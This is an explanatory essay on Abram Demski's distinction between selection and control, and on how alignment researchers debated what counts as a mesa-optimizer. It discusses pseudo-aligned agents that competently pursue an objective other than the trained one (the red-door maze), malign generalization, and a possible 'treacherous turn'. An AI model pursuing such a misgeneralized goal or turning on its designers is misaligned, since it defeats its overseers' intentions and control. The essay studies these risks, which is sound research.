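# Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control, and what counts as a mesa-optimizer

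## The definition of a mesa-optimizer that Demski was answering

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that itself runs an optimization algorithm. The term comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The worry is that training might produce a system that works out for itself how best to reach some goal, and that this goal might not be the one the trainers had in mind. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and defined it by what happens inside the model. They began posting the work on the discussion forum LessWrong on 31 May 2019, and Abram Demski, a researcher who studies the theory of agents, replied there on 2 June. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) pointed out that the definition covers only one of two things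 people mean by "optimization". It includes selection, which is trying out options and keeping the best, but leaves out control, which is steering a single course of events as it unfolds.

### Training as a search over weights

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Once the weights are fixed, the network turns any input, such as a photograph or the state of a game, into an output, such as a label or a move. The designers choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the outputs fall short on training data, and an automated procedure adjusts the weights to lower that score.

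The usual procedure is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with the help of a ball: put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. If J is the loss and ε a small step size, each step replaces every weight θᵢ with

θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

and for small enough ε the loss goes down. The ball may come to rest in a hollow that is not the lowest one.

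Each setting of the weights amounts to a different program, so training is a search through programs. Training scores them only by their results on the training data, so two programs that reach the same results in different ways get the same score. A program may rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. In an example of Hanada's, several training photographs of huskies have snow in the background, and the network may learn the rule that snow means dog. A network can accumulate many such rules. A large enough network could also, in principle, run a search algorithm, because Hanada shows that artificial neurons can reproduce any logic circuit and such a network could therefore carry out any computer program. An example of a search algorithm is a chess program that goes through possible moves, estimates where each one leads and plays the most promising.

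Hubinger and colleagues argued that whether training produces a system that searches or one that follows fixed rules should depend on the task. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that, and the best programs of the time used learned heuristics to guide a search that programmers had written by hand. A training process that favors short programs might also favor search. In a maze, for example, a list of every turn gets longer as the maze grows, while a general procedure for finding paths stays short, so the process might arrive at that procedure even if it only ever sees one maze.

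But some pressures work against search. Search takes time at every decision, so a penalty on running time would favor heuristics worked out beforehand. Gradient descent also moves by small improvements. A half-built search algorithm may be useless, in which case no downhill path leads to the finished one.

### What the definition requires

Under the 2019 definition, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that fits this description. The definition has three requirements, and a system can fail any one of them.

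A mesa-optimizer has to carry out the search internally. An image classifier makes few errors because gradient descent searched through a long series of settings for its weights, but the finished classifier generally computes a label without searching.

The system must also have a space of options to search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" lists possible outputs, policies, plans and strategies, where a policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. Under this definition, a model that is simply a large table, with one stored output for each input, can never be a mesa-optimizer, however good its entries are, because it never compares two candidates.

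Finally, the system has to contain the objective by which it ranks the options. In a chess program, this objective is in the code that scores each position. A network's loss function is normally in the training software, and the network's outputs no longer depend on it after training. If a network does contain an objective, it is somewhere in the weights, where it is harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" had no general, precise definition, and that researchers' limited ability to interpret networks made it hard to tell whether a given model qualified.

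All of these requirements concern how a system works internally. The authors were explicit that behavior cannot settle whether a system is an optimizer, because a system can bring about an outcome very reliably without being one. Their example was a bottle cap, which Demski had thought up in an earlier conversation. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle well, but it runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap, who searched through possible tools for holding water in and chose this one.

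"Risks from Learned Optimization" draws the same line through living things. Evolution, roughly speaking, selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. The paper classifies plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while humans count as optimizers because their brains look for ways to reach goals. Few people will argue that the bottle cap is an optimizer, but excluding plants is harder to accept, since they cope with complicated surroundings and get a good deal done in them. Demski singled out the plant example in his reply.

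### Base objective, mesa-objective and the red doors

If training produces a mesa-optimizer, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and its base objective is whatever it scores models by. The mesa-optimizer is the whole trained model. "Mesa", from a Greek word for "within", is meant as the counterpart of "meta", but "Risks from Learned Optimization" warns against picturing a little agent inside the network.

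The mesa-objective is the objective that the mesa-optimizer's own search uses. It is whatever criterion happened to give good results during training, rather than one a programmer wrote down, and several criteria may have worked equally well.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The reward, which is the base objective, is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent may go to a blue door, in which case its objective has carried over as the designers hoped. It may instead navigate competently to the red objects, which Hubinger and colleagues called pseudo-alignment. The agent might also fail to navigate the new maze,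 but that would be an ordinary failure to generalize. Heading for the red objects is more troubling because the agent is still good at mazes but uses that skill to pursue the wrong objective.

The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, in this example between doors and red things. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the designers wanted. A reward for reaching doors would be an outer alignment failure if the designers wanted the agent to reach the exit and some doors led nowhere.

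Hubinger and colleagues also use the term "behavioral objective" for the objective that a system appears from its behavior to pursue. In the glossary published with the paper, they define it as what "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from a system's actions the reward it seems to pursue. Anything has a behavioral objective in this sense, but a bottle cap's is just to behave like a bottle cap, which is uninformative. A system has a mesa-objective only if it runs an internal search that uses that objective.

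The maze agent could have a behavioral objective without having a mesa-objective. Someone who watches it walk to red objects in many mazes learns its behavioral objective, but not whether the network compares routes and ranks them by whether they end at something red, or has a large stock of reflexes that turn it toward red from wherever it stands. If it compares routes, it is a mesa-optimizer with a mesa-objective. If it relies on reflexes, it has no mesa-objective, so the 2019 definition of inner alignment, read strictly, does not apply to it, even though it reaches the same red object.

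The authors saw some of this difficulty. In a footnote, they explained that their underlying concern was optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they were assuming search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They thought this assumption was reasonable, but wrote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. That is a large concession because the definition of a mesa-optimizer rests on the assumption.

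Usage has since diverged. Hanada, writing for physics students in 2026, still describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that performs an optimization by itself, for instance by planning. Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper, now describes inner alignment more loosely. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes it as the problem of ensuring that models "don't generalize in misaligned ways", and does not mention search. That wording would cover the agent with the red reflexes.

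### Optimization power

An older idea of optimization looks at results and leaves the mechanism open. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure an optimization process by how small a target it hits. List all the outcomes that could have happened, rank them by preference, and count those at least as good as the one that did happen. Then

bits = log₂(number of possibilities / number at least as good as the outcome)

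If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and only 4 are at least as good as the actual one, the process has achieved log₂(256), or 8 bits. *Optimization*, a LessWrong reference entry that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, gives a figure of 19.9 bits for an outcome so good that only one possibility in a million matches it. When outcomes can't simply be counted, a probability measure over them can be used instead.

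Someone has to supply the formula with a preference ordering and a baseline for how likely each outcome would have been without optimization. It needs no information about what is inside the process. Taken alone, then, it would give a bottle cap a fairly high score, since most ways of arranging that much plastic let the water out. To deal with such cases, Yudkowsky added that talk of optimization is only worthwhile if no simpler description makes it unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, one can just say so, without calling the coin an optimizer. The same reasoning excludes the bottle cap, because thinking in terms of a target doesn't help an observer predict what it will do, whereas Hubinger and colleagues exclude it because it doesn't run a search.

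Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless borrowed his unit for their argument about when training should produce search. Suppose the base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend on a model that must cope with N different situations, each of which calls for its own policy. It can spend everything on tuned heuristics, which gives each situation P/N bits. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search that supplies x bits on the spot wherever the model finds itself, and put the rest into heuristics. Each situation then gets

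(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. To take made-up numbers, let P be 1,000 and let a 10-bit search cost 200 bits to build. With 10 situations, heuristics alone give 100 bits each, and adding the search brings that down to 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, heuristics alone give 10 bits each and the search raises this to 8 + 10 = 18. More generally, one more bit of search is worth having as long as it costs the training process fewer than N bits to build, so varied surroundings favor mesa-optimizers. The authors called this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One of these is that the cost of building a search does not depend on how many situations there are.

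The expression adds the two kinds of bits together, which matters for Demski's reply. A bit that training put into the heuristics counts the same as a bit that the model finds by searching, and the total measures how narrowly the behavior hits its target. The definition of a mesa-optimizer, though, depends only on x. If x is zero, the model is a bundle of heuristics, however large the total, and it belongs with the plants and the bottle cap. Such a model could still be very good at reaching a particular outcome, including one that its designers never intended. It would have no mesa-objective, and the 2019 paper has no name for it beyond "learned algorithm", which covers everything that training produces. This leaves open what to call a policy that reliably steers toward a goal without searching for the way there.

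## What Demski means by selection and by control

Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguished processes that actually go through the possibilities one by one from those for which the possibilities are just things that might have happened and didn't. He thought this difference was big enough to split the idea of an optimizer in two. He had no precise definition of either half, so he worked from examples.

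### Simulated annealing and the heat-seeking missile

Demski's main example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard method for finding a good solution when there are too many possibilities to check them all. The program builds a candidate, such as a setting of a neural network's weights, and scores it. Then it repeatedly makes a small random change and scores the result. It keeps improvements and, early on, some changes for the worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. At the end it outputs a single candidate.

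The program can build any candidate in the space and gets a score for it immediately. Trying a bad candidate only uses computing time and doesn't make any other candidate better or worse. Only the final output matters. The simplest process of this kind is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others in a single pass. Annealing can achieve much more because it repeats.

Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Its guidance system has to turn readings from heat sensors into movements of the actuators that change its course. The missile flies only one path and can't try another for comparison. The full result comes only when it hits or misses, although the readings along the way are usually a good guide to which way to turn. Every turn affects both where the missile ends up and which paths are still open to it. The word "control" alludes to control theory, the branch of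 engineering that deals with such systems.

Annealing and the missile both hit a target that is small compared with the alternatives. For annealing, the alternatives are all the candidates the program could have built and scored, while for the missile they are all the other paths it could have flown, which somebody has to specify.

### A heater with 1,024 schedules

To see how much depends on that decision, suppose the aim is to keep a room as close as possible to 20°C with a heater that can be on or off in each of ten half-hour slots. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible schedules.

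A program can do this by selection, using a thermal model of the room to simulate all 1,024 schedules, score each one and output the best. A thermostat does it by control. At the start of each slot, it turns the heater on if the room is below 20°C and off if it isn't. It makes ten decisions and never compares schedules.

If both arrive at the same schedule, and 4 of the 1,024, including this one, do at least as well, Yudkowsky's formula gives 8 bits. There is little to dispute in the program's case, because it went through those 1,024 schedules, its code contains the scoring rule, and anyone can compare its output with a random schedule. Demski called this "a fairly objective situation".

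An observer has to supply the list of 1,024 schedules, because the thermostat never had one, and another observer might supply a different list. Someone could argue that without a thermostat the heater would have stayed on or stayed off, so only two schedules count. In a space of two, the formula can't give more than log₂(2/1) = 1 bit. A schedule that switches back and forth isn't in that space, though, and if it beats both of the schedules that are, the formula divides by zero.

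An observer can also keep all 1,024 schedules and weight them differently. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that compares several such measures, starts from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The score depends on the probability, under that default, of doing at least as well as the agent did. If the people in the house, working the heater by hand, would choose one of the four good schedules a quarter of the time, the thermostat gets only log₂(4) = 2 bits. One commenter objected that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and whoever writes down the default has to know this already.

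The observer also has to supply the objective. This thermostat keeps the room near 20°C, but someone could score it on how much fuel it saves. Demski pointed out that a controller need not contain an explicit objective, so an observer may have to infer one, or may measure the controller against several, none of which is the correct one.

Now suppose someone opens a window that the program's model doesn't include. The schedule the program chose is still among the best four of 1,024 in the model, so the program still has 8 bits as a selector, but the room gets cold. The thermostat responds to the falling temperature by running the heater more, and if the heater is strong enough, the room stays close to 20°C. In other cases the program can do better than the thermostat. If the room has to be warm by the sixth slot and takes two slots to heat up, the program will find a schedule that starts heating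 early, while a thermostat set to come on in the sixth slot will warm it too late.

### Looking for the dividing line

Demski tried several ways of turning his examples into a definition, and found problems with all of them. One was based on the quality of the feedback. A selector typically gets a reliable score for whatever it tries, while a controller gets the full result only when it is too late to change anything. The effort needed to score an option can range from none to infinite. If scoring takes no effort, a program can check every option and output the best. If it takes infinite effort, the program has to commit to one untested option using whatever clues it has, and Demski agreed that this is purely a control process.

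But selection often relies on poor feedback. The common form of gradient descent estimates the loss at each step from a small sample of the training data. A chess program can't directly measure how good a move is, because that would mean playing out every possible continuation, so it searches through the replies, and the replies to those, and roughly estimates how good the resulting positions are. Demski still considered both to be selection, and a thermostat is still a controller even if its thermometer is perfect.

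One commenter thought Demski had things backwards, and that people resort to search when they can't do control theory, rather than falling back on control when search becomes impractical. Someone who wants to heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F could try many on-off patterns for the heater, but none will beat leaving it on while the water is too cold and off when it is too hot. Once the mathematics gives the best action at each moment, search is unnecessary. The commenter compared search to estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin strips, and control theory to solving the integral exactly.

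Demski agreed with most of this, but not with the idea that search is for the unknown and control for the known. Search is most useful in games like chess, where the rules are clear and nothing is hidden. Someone who knows little about a system can't design an optimal controller for it, but can't set up a good search either. The chess example doesn't quite answer the objection, though, because nobody knows how to calculate the best move from a chess position with a formula, and the commenter had that kind of ignorance in mind. The objection is also useful because Demski's description makes it easy to think of a controller as a more limited selector, when the thermostat doesn't compare schedules simply because its task doesn't require it.

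Another possible dividing line is whether a choice affects later ones. It doesn't in annealing, where every candidate stays available and keeps its score whatever the program tries first, but it does in a game, where each move changes which moves are possible next. Demski's counterexample is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Pulling a lever doesn't change any of the machines, so by this criterion the gambler is selecting. To Demski it is still a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull. Trying an unfamiliar machine means giving up whatever the best machine found so far would have paid.

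Demski's preferred definition, which comes from the bandit example, is that only the end result counts in selection, while every step counts in control. Computer scientists distinguish offline algorithms, which can take their time before giving an answer, from online algorithms, which have to act as the data comes in. Gradient descent can run for millions of steps with poor results as long as the final network is good. Few people would train a network that way on a live website, because its performance can drop sharply before it improves. Demski thought that people had become confused about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, because they overlooked this difference. The method grew out of an interest in agents that learn as they act, but researchers very often use it offline to produce a finished agent. Demski was therefore less surprised when simpler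 optimization methods beat it on some problems.

His counterexample this time was natural selection. He regarded it as obviously a selection process, but it looks more like an online algorithm because it never stops to deliver a final answer. Several commenters replied that it isn't obviously a selection process. Natural selection can only modify organisms that already exist, it can't go back, and it has no final output. How well an organism does also depends on earlier steps, because the other organisms around it are a large part of its environment. One commenter went through Demski's list of features and found that natural selection had only one, direct feedback on each candidate, and another commenter disputed even that.

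The remaining reason to call evolution selection is that nature produces many variants side by side and discards most of them. But if the commenters are right, evolution is not a counterexample to the offline-online definition, and the definition looks better than Demski thought. He also doubted the definition because he felt that selection and control were different types of thing, as a map differs from the territory it represents.

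### Search inside control and control inside search

The comparison with maps comes from how the two processes combine in practice. A chess program is a controller because it has to play a real game where every move counts, but it chooses each move by search. According to Demski, this is the best known way to build a very powerful controller. The heating program also becomes a controller that chooses by search if it reads the thermometer after every slot and reruns its simulations from that reading.

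Such a system scores well as a selector if it picks options that rate highly in its world model, which is its map, and scores well as a controller if things turn out well in the world. The open window made these two scores differ. Demski wrote that mixing up selection and control looks to him like "a map/territory error".

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth proposed making this the main distinction. In his example, someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They can compare the rocks one at a time on a balance, or weigh them all first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search that. The procedure can be the same in both cases, but one search runs on the rocks and the other on a map of them. A map takes work to make and can contain mistakes, but it can be reused to answer many later questions. Using the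 balance requires fewer assumptions, and Wentworth noted that many feedback controllers similarly work well even when the engineers' model of the system isn't quite correct.

Wentworth's main argument for drawing the line here is that "counterfactuals always live in a model". The options that a process didn't take exist only in somebody's description of it, which explains why the thermostat's score depended on the observer. But Wentworth's line differs from Demski's. Comparing rocks on a balance is search in the territory, yet it has most of the features of selection, since it tries out options, discards the worse ones and outputs the best.

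Selection and control can also combine in other ways. People often use a search to design a controller, for instance by training a network to steer a robot in many runs of a physics simulation. Evolution has done something similar in the real world. A good search algorithm also has some control inside it, because it has to decide what to try next. Trying a candidate doesn't commit the algorithm to choosing it, but the computing time is gone for good. Some algorithms build a model of which regions of the search space look promising. When each trial takes a lot of computing time, the controller inside the main search may even run a small search of its own to plan the trials.

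### Two kinds of analysis

So much nesting makes it hard to sort systems into selectors and controllers. Near the end of the essay, Demski suggested that the terms might describe two ways of analyzing the same system rather than two kinds of object. Calling something a selection process is a claim that it works internally by having options, trying them and evaluating them, while calling it a control process means considering how effective it is, whatever goes on inside.

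Either analysis can apply to either sort of system. Training a network is a selection process, but researchers who ask how the finished network will handle data it has never seen are looking at it from outside, as something that gets only one chance to act in the real world. Decision theorists, by contrast, look at a controller from inside. They try to identify its beliefs, goals and plans, or work out what these would be if it had any, so that they can solve the control problem by comparing options. It is useful to treat a game-playing program as a controller when predicting whether it will beat a human, and as a selector when studying how it searches through possible moves.

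If the terms describe a point of view, natural selection can look like selection to someone counting variants and like control to someone watching a single history unfold, which fits the failed definitions well. This view is harder to reconcile with the thermostat, which compares no schedules however anyone looks at it. Demski left the question open, saying at the end that he was probably still somewhat confused, particularly about how decision theory can apply to things in the world.

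### The connection to embedded agency

That last puzzle was already the subject of his work with Scott Garrabrant, who was also one of the authors of "Risks from Learned Optimization". Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask how an agent can reason and act when it is part of the world it is acting on. They begin with an agent that isn't. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function: button presses go in and pictures come out. He is outside the game and clever enough to hold all of it in his head. He can therefore work out

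arg max f(a), over all available actions a

where f(a) is the reward that action a would bring and "arg max" stands for the action that makes it largest. In the terms of Demski's later essay, this is selection.

Emmy, their other agent, lives inside the world she wants to change and has no such function. Like the missile, she will take only one action, and that action is just another fact about the world, so it isn't clear what it means for it to be better than the ones she doesn't take. She is also smaller than the world, so she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. Her model will always leave something out, whereas the heating program's model could have included the window.

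Demski and Garrabrant use a choice that should be easy to show why it is hard to evaluate actions an agent won't take. An agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't take the $10. To calculate what taking the $10 would bring, it needs the probability of each result given that it takes the $10. That is the probability that it takes the $10 and gets that result, divided by the probability that it takes the $10. Both probabilities are zero, so the calculation gives 0/0, which is undefined.

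An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better, and let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5. S would then be true. The part about the $5 would be correct, and the part about the $10 would hold because in logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove that this is so. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, then applies:

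□(□S → S) → □S

Here □ means "it is provable that". If one can prove that S is true if it is provable, one can prove S. Given enough time, the agent therefore proves S and takes the $5. Its logic is valid, but what it has proved about the $10 is useless for deciding what to do.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns from experience. But doing something once at random can have different results from being the sort of agent that does it. A security guard might get away with an occasional random theft, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character won't hire someone who steals habitually.

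People easily see that the agent should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest this is because people view the problem from outside. Whoever sets up the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where a different agent could go, and this is "most of the work". An observer who credits the thermostat with 8 bits does something similar by removing its ten decisions and imagining 1,023 other ways to fill the gap. *Embedded Agency* explains why that step is difficult. The later essay adds that judging a selector largely avoids the step, because the selector's alternatives are already laid out, while judging a controller raises what Demski called "all the technical problems of evaluating counterfactuals".

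The two works are also related through subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. Demski and Garrabrant (2018) raised this problem on LessWrong in *Subsystem Alignment*, about seven months before the essay. In the full paper, they warn that an agent designed to build houses shouldn't create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. Designers may be able to avoid this in the parts they plan themselves. Avoiding it is harder when a system solves problems by searching a large space of solutions, because the search may find a mesa-optimizer.

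Demski and Garrabrant call "optimization" and "search" ambiguous terms, and use both for any algorithm that does substantial computation to find something that scores highly on an objective. The missile is hard to classify under this definition, because it computes a great deal but it isn't obvious what it finds. They worry about one search finding another. After separating selection from control, Demski could also describe a search that finds a controller able to steer powerfully toward some outcome without comparing any options.

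## Should a policy that steers without searching count as a mesa-optimizer?

*Selection vs Control* gives five examples, most of them more like an agent than the one before. A bottle cap has no real sensors or moving parts and does one job very predictably. An ordinary thermostat stores its target temperature, but Demski also imagined devices with many sensors and many kinds of correction, where no single part stores a target. He thought of plants as very complex thermostats of this kind, with no apparent internal target. A guided missile may also have a simple world model that tracks where its target is, but it probably calculates its course from formulas instead of comparing possible courses. The last example is the chess program, which searches.

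Only the chess program is an optimizer under the 2019 definition. The missile isn't one, even if it represents both the world and its target, because it doesn't search. Demski thought that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before the chess program, but he didn't say where. He also denied that there was one true distinction that the 2019 paper had missed. Like the maze agent with the red reflexes, a missile-like policy with an unwanted target would fall outside the inner alignment problem as the 2019 paper defined it.

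### Requiring search

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, explained the choice in a reply to Demski, now collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. His intuition was that a selector behaves more coherently in new situations. Given a very unfamiliar input, it still picks an output that scores well on its mesa-objective, whereas a controller may stop working. In the maze example, an agent that compares routes is more dangerous because it could still find its way to something red in a maze with an odd layout, while an agent with a stock of reflexes might walk into walls.

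Mikulik had low confidence in this argument. He thought a system might well behave coherently across a very wide range of inputs without selecting anything. Since "it is ultimately the behaviour that does the damage", he would have preferred a definition based only on behavior, but he and his co-authors hadn't managed to find one. His other, more practical reason for the restriction was that reinforcement learning puts every agent it trains into a controller's position, so if controllers counted as optimizers, it would be hard to talk about learned agents that aren't optimizers.

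Evan Hubinger has defended the search requirement more firmly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that once a model looks through a large space and selects by some criterion, that criterion becomes "an objective of sorts" with a lot of optimization power behind it, and people need it to be one they like. He expected training to produce such models because search is relatively simple and generalizes well. Defining mesa-optimizers by mechanism also gives researchers something to reason from. When Mikulik asked him about a policy that is just a bag of heuristics, Hubinger said he probably wouldn't count it unless the heuristics guided a planning process.

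Participants in a later LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether search has to involve comparing candidates. One took search to mean general problem solving, so that anything counts if it can take a description of a problem from a wide range and return a plan that solves it. In this view, trying out candidates is only one way to search, and an inefficient one. People working on a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Another participant agreed that people might directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, while gradient descent typically evaluates millions, but saw this as a reason not to call human reasoning search. When told that the broad definition would include even lookup tables, the first participant replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

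This version excludes the missile, which can do only one kind of task. It would include a network that could pursue any goal it was given, even if it never compared two options. It keeps the feature that worried Hubinger and Mikulik, that search works in situations training didn't cover, but it no longer matches the distinction between selection and control.

### Including controllers

Demski agreed with Mikulik that a controller without any internal selection is more likely to become incoherent in unfamiliar situations, though he too had low confidence in this. He was more worried about policies like the missile's. The 2019 paper's argument from short programs could also apply to them, since a world model, a target represented in it and a formula for reaching that target might be compact too. Measures meant to prevent mesa-optimizers might fail to prevent such a policy. If someone found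 a way to suppress search by limiting a network's computation, the missile-like policy would be unaffected because it needs so little computation. In the essay, Demski had written that a powerful controller might be severely misaligned without explicitly planning a "treacherous turn", in which a system that has been behaving well turns on its designers.

Mikulik doubted that formulas could handle very complex tasks. A missile that has to choose its own target and evade countermeasures seemed to him to need some kind of search. He acknowledged that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well in complex environments without any search built in. They might have learned to search internally, but he doubted it. Demski asked whether a fairly complex algorithm like the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies, counts as search,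 and neither had a definition that could settle the matter.

A discussion of circuits shows that it may matter little whether a policy searches. Demski had assumed that the smallest circuit for a task would never search, and would instead store something like the results of a search. A commenter pointed out that a circuit can also carry out the search itself, with a size that depends on how long the search takes. A table of answers for n-bit inputs needs 2ⁿ entries. For 30 bits that is over a billion entries, while a search that takes n³ steps would take only 27,000. Demski concluded that the smallest circuit would run a search if it took less than exponential time and memorize the results if it took more. He considered the circuit that doesn't search "exactly as concerning" because it would behave the same way.

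Demski returned to the subject in August 2020, using the terms "mesa-search" and "mesa-control". The LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the Spontaneous Emergence of Learning* had discussed agents trained by reinforcement learning that seemed to have learned a reinforcement learning algorithm of their own. The agents kept improving after researchers froze their weights, so the learning had to be happening in the network's changing activity. Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, had objected that none of this showed the agents were searching. Demski accepted this, but he thought an inner learning algorithm was more worrying than a thermostat-like set of rules because it can adapt to new situations and come up with clever behavior.

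Demski and Hubinger offered different explanations for why a learning algorithm might produce another one inside the agent. Demski suggested that the outer algorithm might get rewards too rarely or adjust too slowly, and that an inner one could make up for this. Hubinger argued that the outer algorithm can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it and received the reward, so if choosing the action well requires learning, the agent has to do that learning itself. Mikulik replied that responding to observations needn't resemble reinforcement learning, and suggested that people stop calling it "learning".

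Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, didn't find the result surprising at all. The experiments used bandit problems, with new slot machines in each episode, so the agent had to try several before sticking with the one that paid most. Shah compared this to an agent playing Pong, which checks where the ball is before moving. He regarded the experiments as almost no evidence of search.

Demski's post makes a similar point with an example about predicting weather. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a system that learns to predict it is doing ordinary learning. If rain makes more rain likely, a single rainy day improves the system's predictions for the next day, which looks a little like learning from one example. If the chance of more rain also increases with each rainy day, the predictions keep improving while the weights stay fixed. If the patterns themselves change over time, a system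 that predicts the weather well has to adapt to so many situations that its model resembles a general learning algorithm, but no step clearly adds a second learner.

Demski first called the inner reinforcement learners significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common in existing systems. After the discussion, he called them "only a small amount of evidence". He still ended up thinking inner alignment problems were much more likely than he had previously believed, because he saw no reason why systems would stop moving along the spectrum from knowing a task to learning new ones.

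The following year, Demski (2021) proposed dropping the search requirement. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* defined a mesa-controller as any strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, whether or not it searches. He argued that equally effective systems are equally concerning. If controllers are less dangerous, they are an easier case to guard against, but they are still part of the problem. He also described a continuum, with no obvious place to draw a line, that runs from brute-force search through search guided by heuristics, methods that repeatedly improve an answer, calculus and decision trees to lookup tables. For example, a program can find the x that makes x² − 6x smallest by trying many values, or it can set the derivative, 2x − 6, to zero and get x = 3 directly.

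Matthew Barnett argued that the 2019 definition excludes humans, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective that people then try to maximize. Yet humans were the 2019 paper's example of mesa-optimizers, and *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of that work on when to expect them, suggests that mesa-optimization helped people survive on the savanna. Hubinger replied that humans probably do count but are "fairly non-central". Barnett also described a small network that can't run a search, in an environment with keys and chests. It learns to go to the nearest key, wherever that key is, so it behaves just like a system whose objective is to get keys. He preferred to talk about malign generalization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something harmful.

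Mikulik conceded a good deal of this. He cared mainly that an agent's own goals can differ from the reward it was trained on, and was happy to give up the claim that such agents are well described as optimizers. Shah wanted people to worry about a middle case, between any harmful generalization and an agent with an explicit search, world model and objective. In this case, it makes sense to call the agent goal-directed, but its goal isn't the one it was trained for. Mikulik said that he usually meant this too by "mesa-optimizer", though "strictly that's sinful".

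The main objection to Demski's broader category is that it may include everything. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked what wouldn't count as a mesa-controller, and suggested saying "competent policy" instead, which covers policies with and without search. Demski then excluded completely myopic policies, such as a question-answering system whose only goal is to answer the current question. Such a system may give wrong answers, but it doesn't steer the world toward any outcome. Demski couldn't say exactly what "myopic" should mean, though, and Ngo thought he was now describing agency. Ngo's objection is a good reason not to use the term "mesa-controller", but it doesn't show that policies without search are safe.

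*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* also considers a narrower definition, under which a mesa-optimizer must represent its objective separately from its world model and combine the two to plan. This would include the missile and exclude the plant. Demski saw an argument that only such systems are likely to be systematically misaligned. A system without an explicit goal may pick up one bad habit, but there is little reason to expect its next bad habit to push in the same direction. He didn't think this argument was enough to replace his broader category, but he thought the narrower definition might be easier to build a theory on.

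Demski later complained, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, that some people expected no inner alignment problem wherever the 2019 paper's assumptions failed. He saw the paper's arguments as only illustrations. One commenter on that post took the opposite view and wanted to reserve "inner alignment" for cases where something manipulates an imperfect internal search. The commenter classed everything else as either a badly chosen training objective or an ordinary failure to generalize. The dispute is partly about labels, since a network that goes after the wrong keys is a problem under either name, but the labels affect which systems researchers test their solutions on.

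### Treating it as a choice of description

In the same exchange with Mikulik, Barnett suggested changing the definition so that a network is a mesa-optimizer if it is useful to interpret it as having goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Tom Everitt, who researches formal models of agents, also recommended Dennett to Mikulik. On this view, the network in the keys example counts as a mesa-optimizer even if it doesn't search, because "it wants keys" predicts what it will do.

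Mikulik thought this left out why the mechanism matters. Any description of a system as pursuing an objective will fail somewhere, and knowing the mechanism helps predict where. If the system contains an evaluation of X and uses it to make decisions, the description will fail where the evaluation doesn't connect properly to the rest of the system or where the world model is wrong. If the system only looks as if it pursues X, an observer has no particular reason to expect the resemblance to continue. He also noted that neuroscientists can study how goals work in the brain, so goals aren't only a matter of interpretation.

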